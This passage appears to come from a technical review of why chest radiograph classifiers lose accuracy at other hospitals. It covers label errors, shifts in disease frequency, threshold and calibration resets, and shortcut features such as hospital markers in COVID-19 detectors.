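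Rafferty and Rajan conclude that the loss depends more on the pair of datasets than on the choice of network, but some of their own figures don't fit this. Among the networks trained in Boston, ResNet-101 scored 0.860 in Alicante and the closely related ResNeXt-101 scored 0.485, although both had scored about 0.87 in Boston. They trained each network only once, from a single random seed, so it is unclear whether a second run would show the same pattern. The averages also include some findings with very few cases. The Alicante data contained only 48 cases of pneumothorax, which leaves about five for the test set, yet pneumothorax counts for a sixth of the mean.

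The failure was more uniform at Stanford, where all 21 networks from the other three hospitals scored between 0.48 and 0.65. The networks may have learned features that don't exist at Stanford. A processing fault, such as scaling the Stanford pixels differently or listing the labels in a different order, would produce similar scores, and the published results can't rule it out. A network trained in Boston reached 0.763 at Stanford in the earlier experiment, so moving between these two hospitals doesn't always reduce performance to chance.

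Rafferty and Rajan put more weight on a second measure, the area under the precision-recall curve, which averages the positive predictive value over all levels of sensitivity. Random guessing would score about one in six here, the share of positive images, rather than 0.5. Networks trained in Alicante scored 0.72 to 0.82 there and 0.16 to 0.25 at Stanford and in Boston. The lower scores confirm that the networks had almost no ability to rank patients at the American hospitals, but they don't explain why.

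The two studies agree on which hospitals' radiographs are hardest for networks trained elsewhere. The average AUC of those networks is lowest at Stanford in both studies, followed by Boston, the NIH and Alicante. The studies disagree on which datasets are best for training. Pooch and colleagues found that networks trained on the Stanford and Boston data performed best at other hospitals, while Rafferty and Rajan found that those trained on the NIH and Alicante data did. The advice to prefer the Stanford and Boston datasets for training therefore has weaker support than the 2019 experiment suggested.

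### Whether the images or the labels are to blame

If every network trained elsewhere does poorly on Stanford's data, its images or labels may be unusual. Cohen and colleagues blame the labels, based partly on the relabeled NIH images and partly on comparisons between networks.

They trained three DenseNets on each dataset, starting from different random weights, and averaged the outputs. They also rescaled the scores separately for each test set so that 0.5 was always the best threshold, so badly placed thresholds could not explain a loss of accuracy. Cardiomegaly, edema and effusion transferred best, and "infiltration", a loose term for hazy areas in the lung, transferred worst. The network trained on NIH data detected pneumonia poorly at other hospitals, and networks that detected it well at other hospitals did poorly against the NIH labels.

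Next they measured how often two networks gave the same yes-or-no answer for the same image, using Cohen's kappa:

κ = (*p_o* − *p_e*) / (1 − *p_e*).

Here *p_o* is the proportion of images on which the networks agree, and *p_e* is the proportion expected by chance. Networks trained on the same data from different starting weights reached a kappa between 0.75 and 0.86, which sets a practical upper limit on agreement.

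Agreement between networks trained at different hospitals was often a poor guide to their accuracy. Some pairs both had a high AUC but disagreed about many individual patients, while others agreed closely but both had a low AUC. The latter pairs are better evidence of a label problem, because both networks made similar predictions on the new images and only the labels for those images differed. However, something in the new images may have caused both networks to make the same errors.

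In a further experiment, Cohen and colleagues trained one network on all the datasets together, with a separate output for each combination of dataset and finding, 90 in all. Each output was a weighted sum of the same 1,024 numbers describing the image. The training procedure penalized the network for using different weights for the same finding in different datasets. If "nodule" meant the same thing at every hospital, the network could use the same weights for all the nodule outputs. The weights converged for cardiomegaly and several other findings, but stayed apart for mass, nodule, fibrosis, lung lesion and pleural thickening. Differing definitions would produce this result, but differing images could too, since a nodule may affect the 1,024 numbers differently when another scanner has recorded it.

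From this they conclude that a hospital should not fine-tune a classifier on its own data, because the classifier may learn only local labeling habits. They suggest naming each output after its source, as in "NIH pneumonia". Yet a hospital may reasonably want a classifier that follows its own radiologists' definition of a finding. Their objection to fine-tuning is weaker where the local labels reflect a legitimate difference in practice than where they are wrong.

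Two experiments that held the labels fixed show that a change in the images alone can reduce accuracy. In one, Rajpurkar and colleagues had a physician use a smartphone to photograph 668 Stanford radiographs on a computer screen. All eight competition classifiers did significantly worse on the photographs, with mean AUC falling by 0.016 and mean MCC by 0.036.

The other experiment found a much larger effect. In *A retrospective study of deep learning generalization across two centers*, Menéndez Fernández-Miranda, Marqués Fraguela and colleagues (2024) trained a network to distinguish COVID-19 radiographs from normal ones using images from one Spanish hospital, then tested it on images from another nearby. Three radiologists applied the same written criteria to the images from both hospitals, and a COVID-19 label also required a positive PCR test, which detects the virus's genetic material.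 All the training images came from one model of Fujifilm machine.

At the second hospital, the AUC fell by 0.098 on images from the same model of Fujifilm machine. On images from a Carestream machine, which processes images differently, it fell by a further 0.091. On images from a General Electric machine, it fell by another 0.146, down to chance. The General Electric detector converts X-ray exposure into pixel values linearly, while the other two convert it logarithmically. Menéndez Fernández-Miranda and colleagues consider this difference the main obstacle to transfer.

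The network was trained on only 300 images, however, and each test set had 94. A network trained on 100,000 images from many machines might perform much better. The patients also differed between machines, so the three steps don't isolate the effect of the machines. Even so, the experiment shows that image differences can reduce accuracy even when the labels agree.

### How label errors create or hide a loss

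The labels are worse than the internal AUCs suggest. Rafferty and Rajan asked two board-certified radiologists to check the labels on 120 images from each of the Boston and Stanford datasets, 20 for each of six labels. The radiologists agreed with 52% and 59% of the Boston labels and with 49% and 50% of the Stanford labels. They agreed with 75% to 85% of the "no finding" labels, but with only 45% and 40% of the pneumonia labels in Boston and 35% and 15% at Stanford.

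Each of these percentages is based on 20 images, and most of the sample consists of positive labels for particular diseases, where errors are concentrated, so the percentages don't describe the datasets as a whole. The two radiologists also disagreed about whether the label was right for roughly one image in five.

Rafferty and Rajan then read the original reports for the disputed images. At Stanford, 64 of 70 reports supported the radiologists against the label, as did 61 of 71 in Boston, which means that the program had misread those reports. The audit suggests that two programs built on similar rules make the same mistakes, which could explain why they gave nearly the same labels to the Boston reports. Cohen and colleagues had instead taken that agreement as evidence that better labeling software would not help much.

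A little algebra shows what such errors do to an AUC. Suppose a classifier's true AUC is *A*. Let *a* be the share of patients labeled positive who really have the finding, and *b* the share of patients labeled negative who have it. If the errors are unrelated to anything in the image, the measured AUC is

0.5 + (*A* − 0.5)(*a* − *b*).

Suppose a hypothetical classifier has a true AUC of 0.90 at two hospitals. At the first, 90% of the radiographs labelled positive and 2% of those labelled negative truly show the disease, and the measured AUC is 0.85. At the second, these shares are 60% and 5%, and the measured AUC is 0.72. The classifier ranks patients equally well at both hospitals, but the difference in label errors makes its AUC appear 0.13 lower at the second.

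Label errors at the source hospital can hide a real loss of accuracy at another. If *a* − *b* is 0.70 at the source, a true AUC of 0.90 measures as 0.78. If the true AUC then falls to 0.85 at a hospital where a panel of radiologists has labeled every image correctly, the measured AUC rises to 0.85, an apparent gain of 0.07 despite a real loss of 0.05. The rise that Chapagai and colleagues measured in Hanoi could hide a similar loss. Zech and colleagues had already pointed out in 2018 that a network trained and tested on noisy labels might do better on an external set of clear cases that a physician had selected and labeled.

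Label errors are often not random, though. If only 35% of the Stanford pneumonia labels were correct and the errors were random, even a perfect classifier would score no higher than 0.675. Pooch and colleagues' Stanford network reached 0.762, so either the two radiologists rejected too many labels, or the errors follow a pattern that a network can learn from the images. For example, a program that misreads "no evidence of pneumonia" will make more errors on patients whose doctors had reason to suspect pneumonia, and their radiographs may show signs of illness.

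If a network learns patterns in how a program labels images, its measured accuracy rises on the internal test and at other hospitals that use the same program, but not at hospitals that label their images differently. This may partly explain why the Stanford and Boston networks did fairly well on each other's test sets.

The labels used in training also affect accuracy. *Effect of Radiology Report Labeler Quality on Deep Learning Models* (2021) compares DenseNet-121 networks trained on the same Stanford images with labels from different programs. On the same test set, the network trained with the best program's labels had a weighted average AUC of 0.87, compared with 0.83 for the next best. This 0.04 difference is as large as the gap between the Boston and Stanford networks on the Stanford test set.

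Comparing two of the earlier results gives the strongest hint that test labels matter. Pooch and colleagues and Chapagai and colleagues both trained DenseNet-121 on radiographs from the NIH and tested it on radiographs from Stanford. Each used eight labels, seven of which were the same. Performance fell by 0.152 in the first study and 0.033 in the second. Pooch and colleagues took their Stanford labels from the radiology reports and counted every uncertain mention as negative, so a network was penalized for giving a high score to a patient whom the radiologist suspected of having pneumonia. Chapagai and colleagues used the consensus of three or five radiologists. They also used larger images and a much smaller test set (720 radiographs), so the labels may not account for the whole difference.

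### A loss within one hospital

A model's AUC can also fall within the same hospital. Researchers at the University of Chicago trained a DenseNet-121 to recognize COVID-19 on radiographs from 9,860 patients, collected between early 2020 and February 2021. Its AUC on the held-out patients was 0.76. *Impact of retraining and data partitions on the generalizability* (Shenouda, Whitney and colleagues, 2024) reports an AUC of 0.67 on 5,893 other patients from the same institution, whose images ran from March 2020 to January 2022. The labels came from PCR tests in both groups, so a change in how radiologists read or reported the images can't explain the fall.

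Shenouda and colleagues had already checked the patients' age, sex and vaccination status, the severity of the disease, the imaging equipment and the image dates, but none of these explained the gap in AUC. They then retrained the network 200 times on random resamples of the original training patients. On the original test set, the mean AUC of these networks was 0.71 and the highest was 0.73, so none matched the published 0.76. On the newer patients, the mean was 0.66. The gap between the two groups shrank from 0.09 to 0.05.

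Shenouda and colleagues conclude that the first result was probably due in part to a lucky split of the data. Resampling with replacement leaves some patients out of each training set, which could by itself lower the AUC. If it had, the AUC on the newer patients should have dropped by a similar amount, but it dropped by only 0.01. The remaining gap of 0.05 is unexplained.

This kind of luck could affect any comparison that starts from a single trained network, including those by Pooch and colleagues and by Rafferty and Rajan. If the internal AUC is too high by chance, the network will seem to lose accuracy at any other hospital where it is tested.

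## How disease frequency and thresholds change the errors

A classifier can rank patients well at a new hospital and still miss nearly every case. When Chapagai and colleagues tested their NIH-trained DenseNet-121 at Stanford, its AUC for edema was 0.83. But with the threshold they had chosen at the NIH, it flagged only one of the 121 radiographs that showed edema. This can happen because the AUC depends only on the order of the scores. Clinicians see either a flag, which also depends on the threshold, or a percentage, which also depends on calibration.

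*Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* (Flores, Smith and colleagues, 2025) explains that the AUC measures how a classifier would perform if it were ideally calibrated, not how it performs with the scores it actually produces. A classifier that gives every patient with pneumonia a score of 2% and everyone else 1% has an AUC of 1, but with a threshold of 50% it would miss every case of pneumonia.

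### One classifier at two disease frequencies

Suppose a classifier flags 80% of patients with pneumonia and 10% of patients without it, at every hospital. In the data of Zech and colleagues, 34.2% of the Mount Sinai images and 1.2% of the NIH images are labeled positive for pneumonia. With these frequencies, 1,000 patients at each hospital would give the following results.

| | Mount Sinai | NIH |
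|---|---|---|
| Patients with pneumonia | 342 | 12 |
| Flagged, with pneumonia | 274 | 10 |
| Flagged, without pneumonia | 66 | 99 |
| Missed cases | 68 | 2 |
| Positive predictive value | 81% | 9% |
| Share of unflagged patients with pneumonia | 10% | 0.3% |

A flag is right four times out of five at Mount Sinai and about one time in eleven at the NIH, although sensitivity and specificity are the same at both sites. A negative result is much more reassuring at the NIH.

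The same effect occurred in the real networks. Zech and colleagues set the threshold separately on each test set so that sensitivity was about 95%. The Mount Sinai network's positive predictive value was 48.2% on Mount Sinai radiographs and 1.4% on NIH radiographs. Its specificity also fell, from 43.2% to 17.5%, but the difference in disease frequency alone would have lowered the predictive value to about 2%. The NIH network's predictive value rose from 1.5% on NIH radiographs to 40.1% on Mount Sinai radiographs, even though it ranked patients less well at Mount Sinai.

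Other common measures depend on disease frequency too. In *Deployment of Image Analysis Algorithms under Prevalence Shifts*, Godau, Kalinowski and colleagues (2023) trained networks for 30 medical image tasks and changed only the mix of classes in the test images. The F1 score differed by as much as 0.46 from its value on the development data.

### Correcting a probability for a new frequency

The percentage on the screen has to change with the frequency too. Under label shift, the odds in each score have to be multiplied by *r*, the overall odds of pneumonia at the target divided by the overall odds at the source. This follows from Bayes' rule. If π_S is the frequency of pneumonia at the source, the odds for an image *x* there are

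*P_S*(1|*x*) / *P_S*(0|*x*) = [*P_S*(*x*|1) / *P_S*(*x*|0)] × [π_S / (1 − π_S)].

The first factor on the right compares how often such an image occurs in patients with and without pneumonia. If *P*(*X*|*Y*) is the same at both hospitals, so is this factor. Only the second factor, the overall odds of pneumonia, differs at the target hospital, so the odds of pneumonia given the image change by a factor of *r*.

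For a classifier that moves from Mount Sinai to the NIH, *r* is 0.0121 / 0.520, or about 1/43. A score of 50%, which is odds of 1, becomes odds of 1/43, or a probability of 2.3%. A score of 87% becomes 14%. An NIH patient would need a score of almost 98% before correction to have an even chance of pneumonia. Inside the network, the correction subtracts 3.76, the natural logarithm of 43, from *z_c*. Every patient's *z_c* falls by the same amount, so the order of the patients and the AUC do not change.

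Zech and colleagues found calibration errors of about this size. Their calibration slopes ranged from 0.047, for the Mount Sinai network at the NIH, to 10.4, for the NIH network at Mount Sinai. If these slopes relate observed frequency to predicted probability, as calibration plots usually do, the ideal slope is 1, and a slope of 0.047 means that the observed frequency rose by only about half a percentage point for every 10-point rise in the score. The frequency correction alone would produce a similar slope, since it maps scores of 0 to 50% onto 0 to 2.3%, an average slope of 0.046.

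The correction would not give reliable probabilities at the NIH, because *P*(*X*|*Y*) is probably not the same at the two hospitals. If only the frequency had changed, the AUC would have stayed the same, as would sensitivity and specificity at a fixed threshold, but the AUC fell. Part of the gap in frequency also probably comes from Mount Sinai's looser labels. The 2.3% illustrates how large the effect of frequency can be, but an NIH patient's real probability could be quite different.

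Godau and colleagues tested how well this kind of correction works when its assumption holds. They resampled their test images so that the most common class was up to ten times as frequent as the rarest, and calibration error generally grew with the imbalance. Temperature scaling, a popular recalibration method that divides the network's outputs by a constant, was not enough. With two classes, this is because a score of 50% corresponds to *z* = 0, which remains zero when divided by any constant. The score therefore stays at 50% when it should fall to 2.3%.

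Godau and colleagues therefore also added a constant, and weighted the calibration images by the expected frequencies at the new hospital. This kept the calibration error close to zero, even when the expected frequencies were slightly wrong, and required no labeled images from the new hospital. In a simulation, *Distribution-free uncertainty quantification for classification under label shift* (2021) found that estimated frequencies worked almost as well as the true ones. But resampling a single dataset doesn't change how each class looks, so neither result shows whether these methods work when the images also change.

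### When the scanner has changed instead

Suppose a new X-ray machine makes lungs look paler, so the model overestimates every patient's odds of pneumonia by a factor of four, even though the disease is as common as before. A patient whose true probability is 20% (odds of 1 to 4) now gets a score of 50% (odds of 1 to 1).

If the hospital takes the frequency of pneumonia from its medical records, *r* is 1 and the correction leaves the wrong score unchanged. If software estimates the frequency from the scores, the higher scores will make pneumonia seem more common than it is. With an estimated *r* of 4, the correction raises the 50% to 80%, making the error worse. Roschewitz and colleagues warn about this damage to calibration.

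A change of scanner needs a different correction. *Automatic correction of performance drift under acquisition shift in medical image classification* (Roschewitz, Khara and colleagues, 2023) describes a method that adjusts scores from the new scanner so that their distribution matches the old scanner's. The median score on the new scanner becomes the old median, the 95th percentile becomes the old 95th percentile, and so on.

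They tested this on mammograms, with a threshold that made sensitivity and specificity equal on the original scanner. On three other scanners the classifier still ranked patients well, but sensitivity and specificity moved apart. Matching the scores largely restored the balance. On the worst-affected scanner, the sum of sensitivity and specificity rose from 1.295 to 1.651. About 250 unlabelled examinations from the new scanner were enough for the matching.

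This method fails when the frequency of disease has changed. The hypothetical classifier in the first table flags 34% of patients at Mount Sinai. If the NIH matched its scores to Mount Sinai's, the classifier would also flag 34% of NIH patients, or 340 per 1,000. At most 12 of those 340 could have pneumonia, so the positive predictive value would be below 4%, compared with 9% without the matching.

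### Thresholds at other hospitals

Chapagai and colleagues chose the threshold for each finding that gave the highest F1 score on NIH validation images, then used the same thresholds on images from Stanford and Hanoi. Sensitivity fell sharply for some findings and rose for others.

| Network | Finding | Tested at | Sensitivity at the NIH | Sensitivity at the new hospital |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet-121 | Edema | Stanford | 0.424 | 0.008 |
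| DenseNet-121 | Cardiomegaly | Stanford | 0.409 | 0.136 |
| Vision transformer | Atelectasis | Stanford | 0.495 | 0.700 |
| Vision transformer | Fibrosis | Hanoi | 0.202 | 0.447 |

Disease frequency alone cannot explain these changes, because it does not affect sensitivity at a fixed threshold. The images, the patients or the labels must have differed in some other way. The labels are a plausible cause for cardiomegaly. The Stanford panel marked cardiomegaly on 31% of the radiographs, compared with 2.5% at the NIH, and may have counted milder enlargement that the network scored below the threshold.

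Rafferty and Rajan also chose thresholds by F1 score and kept them at other hospitals, but their networks mostly erred in the other direction, with very high sensitivity and very low specificity. Many of those networks had external AUCs near 0.5, so no threshold could have made them useful. The networks that still ranked patients well give the clearest evidence of a threshold problem. A ConvNeXt-B network trained at the NIH had an AUC of 0.869 there and 0.873 in Alicante, but its average specificity over the six labels fell from 0.641 to 0.001, while its sensitivity rose from 0.892 to 1.000. In Alicante, it marked almost every patient positive for almost every label, including "no finding".

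An experiment on a different task shows that a change in the images alone can invalidate a threshold. *From Augmentation to Synthetic Evidence* (2026) describes detectors that try to tell computer-generated radiographs from real ones, with a threshold meant to give 5% false alarms on real NIH images. On 957 real radiographs from Indiana, the false alarm rate was 59.4% for the main detector and 15.9% for a version built on a medical image model. All 957 were real, so neither labeling errors nor a change in class frequency can explain the increase. However, such detectors may rely on subtle traces of image processing and could be more sensitive to a change of hospital than a pneumonia classifier is.

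Smaller changes also occur between hospitals with similar equipment. *Application of a validated prostate MRI deep learning system* reports on datasets from several institutions with scanners from the same manufacturer. Thresholds that gave at least 90% sensitivity in one dataset gave between 74% and 97% in the others.

### Resetting the threshold and the scores

A hospital can reset the threshold for each finding separately by running the unchanged classifier on a sample of its own recent patients, for whom it has reliable labels. Suppose that 50 of them have edema and the hospital wants a sensitivity of 90%. It puts the threshold just below the 45th highest score among those 50 patients. It then counts how many patients without edema score above the threshold and decides whether it can accept that many false alarms.

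If the probabilities are well calibrated, the hospital can instead derive the threshold from how harmful it considers each kind of error. Suppose it considers a missed pneumonia nine times as harmful as a false alarm. For a patient with probability *p* of pneumonia, the expected harm is 9*p* without a flag and 1 − *p* with one, so the classifier should flag everyone above 10%. If only the frequency of pneumonia had changed, the equivalent threshold for NIH patients would be 83% on uncorrected Mount Sinai scores.

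The threshold and the scores therefore have to change together. In the earlier example of 1,000 patients, correcting the scores lowered the highest one from 87% to 40%, so a hospital that kept its threshold at 50% would no longer flag anyone.

The usual ways of recalibrating scores are versions of one formula:

new log-odds = *a* + *b* × old log-odds.

The frequency correction sets *b* to 1 and *a* to the logarithm of *r*. Temperature scaling sets *a* to 0 and changes only *b*. Platt scaling fits both numbers to labeled images. If those images come from the new hospital, it can correct for a change in disease frequency and for some changes in the images.

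As long as *b* is positive, none of these methods changes how patients are ranked, so none can restore lost AUC. Resetting the threshold only changes whether the loss leads to more missed cases or more false positives. When Zech and colleagues held the Mount Sinai network's sensitivity at 95%, it flagged 57% of the patients without pneumonia at Mount Sinai and 83% of those at the NIH.

A well-calibrated classifier isn't necessarily useful. Flores and colleagues give the example of a forecast that assigns everyone the average frequency. A program that displayed "pneumonia, 1.2%" for every NIH patient would be perfectly calibrated, but it wouldn't help a clinician distinguish one patient's risk from another's. Scores can also be right on average but wrong for particular groups. If a classifier scores portable images too high and other images too low, a single correction for the whole hospital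 may hide both errors.

Developers can try to make calibration more robust before they know where a classifier will be used. Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?*, trained 420 models on eight tasks, including distinguishing normal from abnormal chest radiographs at Stanford and in Boston. Models that started from foundation models (large pretrained networks) were better calibrated after a shift than models trained from scratch. For single models, adding some unrelated pictures of textures to the calibration images also helped. But better calibration after a shift often came with worse calibration on data from the original setting, including on the chest radiograph task.

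Results at the source hospital also don't reliably show which calibration method will work best elsewhere. *MVC-Bench* (2026) compared seven methods on models that process both images and text, using retinal photographs, chest radiographs and tissue slides. The methods' rankings before and after a shift were only weakly related.

### How much of the harm is cheap to repair

Many of the errors in these studies look easy to fix. The NIH network still had an AUC of 0.83 for edema at Stanford. If its scores for images with and without edema roughly follow bell curves of equal width, a new threshold could catch 80% of the cases with a specificity of about 70%, without retraining. When only the frequency of disease has changed, the hospital needs one new number for each finding, which it can estimate from its own records. On this view, a sensitivity of 0.008 results from a mistake in setting up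 the classifier and is weak evidence about whether the network can recognize edema.

This is a good reason not to conclude from such figures that the networks have learned nothing useful. Chapagai and colleagues recommend choosing new thresholds on a local sample before use. Rafferty and Rajan are more pessimistic and write that recalibration is rarely possible when a classifier moves between institutions. Part of the difficulty is finding enough cases, since 1,000 patients at the NIH's frequency would include only about 12 with pneumonia.

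Someone also has to know that recalibration is needed, and researchers seldom mention it. Godau and colleagues looked at 53 papers from 2020 to early 2023 that used the same datasets as their own study, and only one explicitly mentioned recalibration. A hospital would also have to know what had changed, because correcting for disease frequency or for a new scanner can make matters worse in the wrong situation.

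Radiologists would quickly notice a classifier that reported pneumonia and "no finding" in nearly every patient. They could take much longer to notice one that almost never flagged edema, because they would also expect no flag on a normal radiograph.

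## Classifiers that learn the hospital instead of the disease

Resetting a threshold is useful only if the classifier ranks patients by signs of disease. Some classifiers rank them partly by a shortcut, a feature that predicts the label in the source data without being a sign of the disease. For example, if most pneumonia cases in a dataset come from one hospital, the lettering that hospital prints on its radiographs predicts pneumonia. A classifier that relies on the lettering will do well on an internal test, because the test images carry the same lettering, but may do badly at other hospitals.

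### How training produces a shortcut

Training adjusts the weights of the 1,024 image features in *z* = *w* · *h* + *b* in small steps, so as to lower the cross-entropy loss. For one image, the slope of the loss with respect to *z* is *p* − *y*, so each step changes the weight of feature *h_k* in proportion to the average, over the training images, of

(*y* − *p*) *h_k*.

If the network starts by giving every image the same score, equal to the overall frequency of pneumonia, the average gradient for each weight is, up to sign, the covariance between that weight's feature and the label. The weights that grow fastest at first are therefore those whose features covary most strongly with the label. The calculation is the same whether a feature describes the lung or the corner of the image.

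Shortcuts often have the larger covariance. The metal marker that shows left and right has sharp edges, and filters pretrained on ImageNet already respond to edges and shapes. Early pneumonia may be a faint haze behind the ribs that looks different in each patient, so the earlier layers may have to change a lot before any of the 1,024 numbers varies with it.

As the weight on the marker grows, the images it classifies correctly get scores close to their labels. The difference between label and score, *y* − *p*, is then nearly zero for those images, so they hardly affect training. If the marker predicts the label perfectly, the loss can fall almost to zero before the network has learned anything about the lungs. If the marker is imperfect, some errors remain and push the network toward other features, so a network can use a shortcut and still detect some disease.

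### When using the hospital is legitimate

Radiologists also use information from outside the lungs. They correctly expect more pneumonia in intensive care than in an outpatient clinic.

The correction for disease frequency uses the same idea. A hospital's overall odds of pneumonia serve as a prior, the estimate before anyone looks at the image. The log of these odds is 3.76 higher at Mount Sinai than at the NIH. A network that identifies the hospital and adds 3.76 to *z* for every Mount Sinai image gives better probabilities for patients at those two hospitals than one that does not adjust for the hospital.

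The same behavior causes errors at a third hospital. Suppose a patient in Indiana, where 1.0% of images showed pneumonia, has a radiograph in which the lungs give no evidence either way. The correct estimate of the probability of pneumonia is 1%. But if the image resembles those from Mount Sinai in contrast or markings, the network may estimate 34%, the frequency at Mount Sinai. That prior is wrong for this patient because it comes from patients whose images merely look similar, not from the population to which the patient belongs.

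Even a correct prior can mislead a clinician who doesn't know that the score includes it. In an article from the University of Washington's Allen School (2021), the researcher Alex DeGrave describes a system that estimates that a patient is elderly and therefore assigns a higher risk of COVID-19. DeGrave calls this shortcut "not wrong per se", but unexpected and not transparent. A clinician who assumes the score reflects only the lungs and then adjusts for the patient's age will count age twice.

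### Pneumonia at two pooled hospitals

Zech and colleagues trained a DenseNet-121 on radiographs from both Mount Sinai and the NIH. Its AUC for pneumonia was 0.931 on held-out patients from the two hospitals, but significantly lower on the Indiana images, at 0.815.

The AUC of 0.931 is also much higher than the same network's AUC within either hospital, which was 0.805 at Mount Sinai and 0.733 at the NIH. Networks trained at only one hospital had done about as well on that hospital's patients, so pooling the data barely changed how well a network could tell sick from healthy patients at the same hospital.

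The extra accuracy came from comparing patients across hospitals. The published predictive values imply that about 92% of the pneumonia images in the pooled test set came from Mount Sinai, while about 80% of the images without pneumonia came from the NIH. Roughly three-quarters of the pairs used to calculate the AUC therefore compare patients from different hospitals. To reach an overall AUC of 0.931, the network must have ranked about 98% of those pairs correctly.

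Zech and colleagues also tested a rule that does not use the radiograph and scores each patient by the average frequency of pneumonia at their hospital. Its AUC on the pooled test was 0.861. Because the rule gives only two possible scores, its AUC is the average of its sensitivity (92%) and specificity (80%). The rule cannot distinguish between patients at the same hospital, yet its pooled AUC was higher than the network's AUC within either hospital.

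A network can follow this rule only if it can recognize the hospital from the image, which turned out to be easy. A network trained to do so correctly identified 22,050 of 22,062 NIH images and 8,386 of 8,388 Mount Sinai images, over 99.9% of each. It did slightly worse on Indiana's images, identifying 737 of 771. The metal markers were a strong clue, but removing them would not have prevented identification. Zech and colleagues divided each of 100 NIH images into 49 regions and found that, on average, 36 of them were enough to identify the hospital with at least 95% certainty.

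Training at a single hospital does not remove the problem. Another network separated portable radiographs taken on Mount Sinai's wards from those taken in its emergency department without error in 6,254 test images. The pneumonia rate was 41.1% on the wards and 32.8% in the emergency department. The two departments used machines from different manufacturers, and the emergency department's images were stored with black and white reversed. Zech and colleagues noticed this only when they looked through the images by hand.

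At Indiana, the pooled network's AUC of 0.815 was higher than that of either single-hospital network, though with so few positive images the differences could be due to chance. Pooling may well have improved the network, but it certainly produced an internal AUC that did not reflect the performance clinicians would have seen at any of the three hospitals.

### Varying only the link between hospital and disease

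The pooled experiment's result could have other explanations, because Mount Sinai and Indiana differ in many ways besides the frequency of pneumonia. Zech and colleagues therefore built five artificial cohorts from the same two collections. Each cohort had 10,000 patients from each hospital and an overall pneumonia rate of 5%, with equal rates in men and women. The cohorts differed only in how the pneumonia cases were divided between the hospitals.

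The "hospital alone" column below gives the AUC of a rule that looks only at the hospital, calculated from the rates in each cohort.

| Pneumonia at Mount Sinai | Pneumonia at NIH | Hospital alone | Network, both hospitals | Network, Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.76 | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 9% | 1% | 0.71 | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 5% | 5% | 0.50 | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.71 | 0.807 | 0.703 |
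| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.76 | 0.849 | 0.683 |

When the rates were equal, the network did about as well in Indiana as on its internal test. As the rates became more unequal, the internal AUC rose and the gap between the internal and Indiana results widened.

The researchers set the association between hospital and pneumonia themselves, which supports a causal reading. The machines, labeling methods and training set size were the same in every cohort, so none of them can explain why the internal AUC rose. It also rose when the NIH had nearly all the cases, which rules out something peculiar to pneumonia at Mount Sinai as the cause.

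The evidence that the shortcut made the networks worse in Indiana is weaker. The confidence intervals for 0.641 and 0.732 overlap widely, and the published significance tests compare each network's internal and external results, not the Indiana results with one another. Adding the same amount to every Indiana image's score would also leave their order, and so the AUC, unchanged. For the AUC to fall, either that amount must vary between Indiana patients or the network must have learned less about pneumonia. The second is plausible in the most unequal cohorts, where 99% of the positive examples came from one hospital.

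### COVID-19 detectors

In early 2020 few radiographs of COVID-19 were available, and many teams combined a small collection of positive images with a large older dataset of negative ones. Any feature that identified an image's source therefore also identified its diagnosis. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) rebuilt this kind of detector in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* to find out what it had learned.

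The first of two datasets combined 408 radiographs from a public COVID-19 collection, mostly gathered from figures in publications and from websites, with the 112,120 images of the NIH dataset. The second was meant to have more similar sources. It combined 1,596 COVID-19-positive images from hospitals in the Valencia region of Spain with 96,270 negative images from PadChest, which comes from the same region.

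A DenseNet-121 trained on the NIH-based dataset had an AUC of 0.992 on held-out images and 0.76 on the Spanish dataset. When the model was trained on the Spanish dataset and tested on the NIH-based one, the AUC fell from 0.995 to 0.70, so drawing both of the Spanish dataset's sources from one region did not prevent the drop. The Allen School described the first drop as a halving of accuracy, but more exactly, the AUC's margin over chance (0.5) fell by about half, from 0.49 to 0.26.

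DeGrave and colleagues tested other explanations. Simpler networks transferred no better, so the size of the DenseNet was not the cause. The labels might also have differed, since images chosen for publication probably show obvious disease, while a positive laboratory test was enough for the Spanish label. But when they counted a Spanish image as positive only if a radiologist had also noted signs of COVID-19, the performance of the network trained on those labels still fell from 0.973 to 0.74.

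The researchers then looked for the features that the detectors used. Saliency maps, which mark the pixels with the most influence on a score, sometimes highlighted the lungs, but also the left-right markers, arrows, image borders and diaphragm. The researchers also trained generative networks to make negative images look positive and positive images look negative. The generative networks changed the haziness of the lungs, as a radiologist would expect, but they also added or removed markers and changed the brightness of the borders. The detectors reliably gave the altered images the opposite diagnosis.

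Direct edits to the images gave stronger evidence because they changed one thing at a time. DeGrave and colleagues swapped the markers, which show only which side of the body is which, between a negative and a positive radiograph. With the positive image's marker, the negative image's log-odds of COVID-19 rose from −13.86 to −0.01, or from a probability of about one in a million to almost 50%. The reverse swap lowered the positive image's log-odds from 10.00 to 4.37, still a probability of nearly 99%. Moving the shoulders of a negative image to the top corners, where they tend to appear in positive images, also raised its score. Swapping random patches of the same size had much smaller effects. These edits show that a marker can strongly affect the score, but too few images were edited to show how often it does.

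#### Why an external test can miss a shortcut

The drop in AUC exposed the shortcuts that the two datasets did not share. DeGrave and colleagues point out that a shortcut present in both would have contributed to the external AUC. If men have COVID-19 more often than women in both datasets, a network that recognizes sex will seem to detect some COVID-19 in either one. They showed that networks trained on one dataset can recognize sex and view (AP or PA) in the other with an AUC of about 0.95 or higher. Half the margin over chance was lost in the external test, and shared shortcuts might explain part of the rest, so they concluded that only a minority of the performance came from real signs of COVID-19.

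The argument is sound, but the paper's description of the patients suggests that the two shortcuts it tested, sex and radiographic view, contributed little. Women made up a smaller share of the COVID-19 collection than of the negative images in both datasets, but only by about eight percentage points. A rule based on sex alone would have an AUC of roughly 0.54 in either dataset. The association between view and COVID-19 was reversed between the datasets. AP images were less common in the COVID-19 collection than at the NIH (26% against 40%), but far more common among the Spanish positives than in PadChest (58% against 5%). A network that had learned from the NIH-based dataset to treat an AP view as evidence against COVID-19 would have been misled by the Spanish images.

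An external AUC can therefore understate or overstate what a network has learned about a disease. DeGrave and colleagues also found that shoulder position differed in the same way in both datasets, and nobody has measured how much that added to the AUC of 0.76.

### Chest drains and other treatment devices

Treatment creates shortcuts that most hospitals share. Doctors everywhere put chest drains into patients with a pneumothorax, so a drain predicts the label wherever the classifier is used. Zech and colleagues warn that a network may learn to detect an obvious drain instead of a subtler pneumothorax, and that in an emergency department it could then miss the condition in new patients because they have no drain yet.

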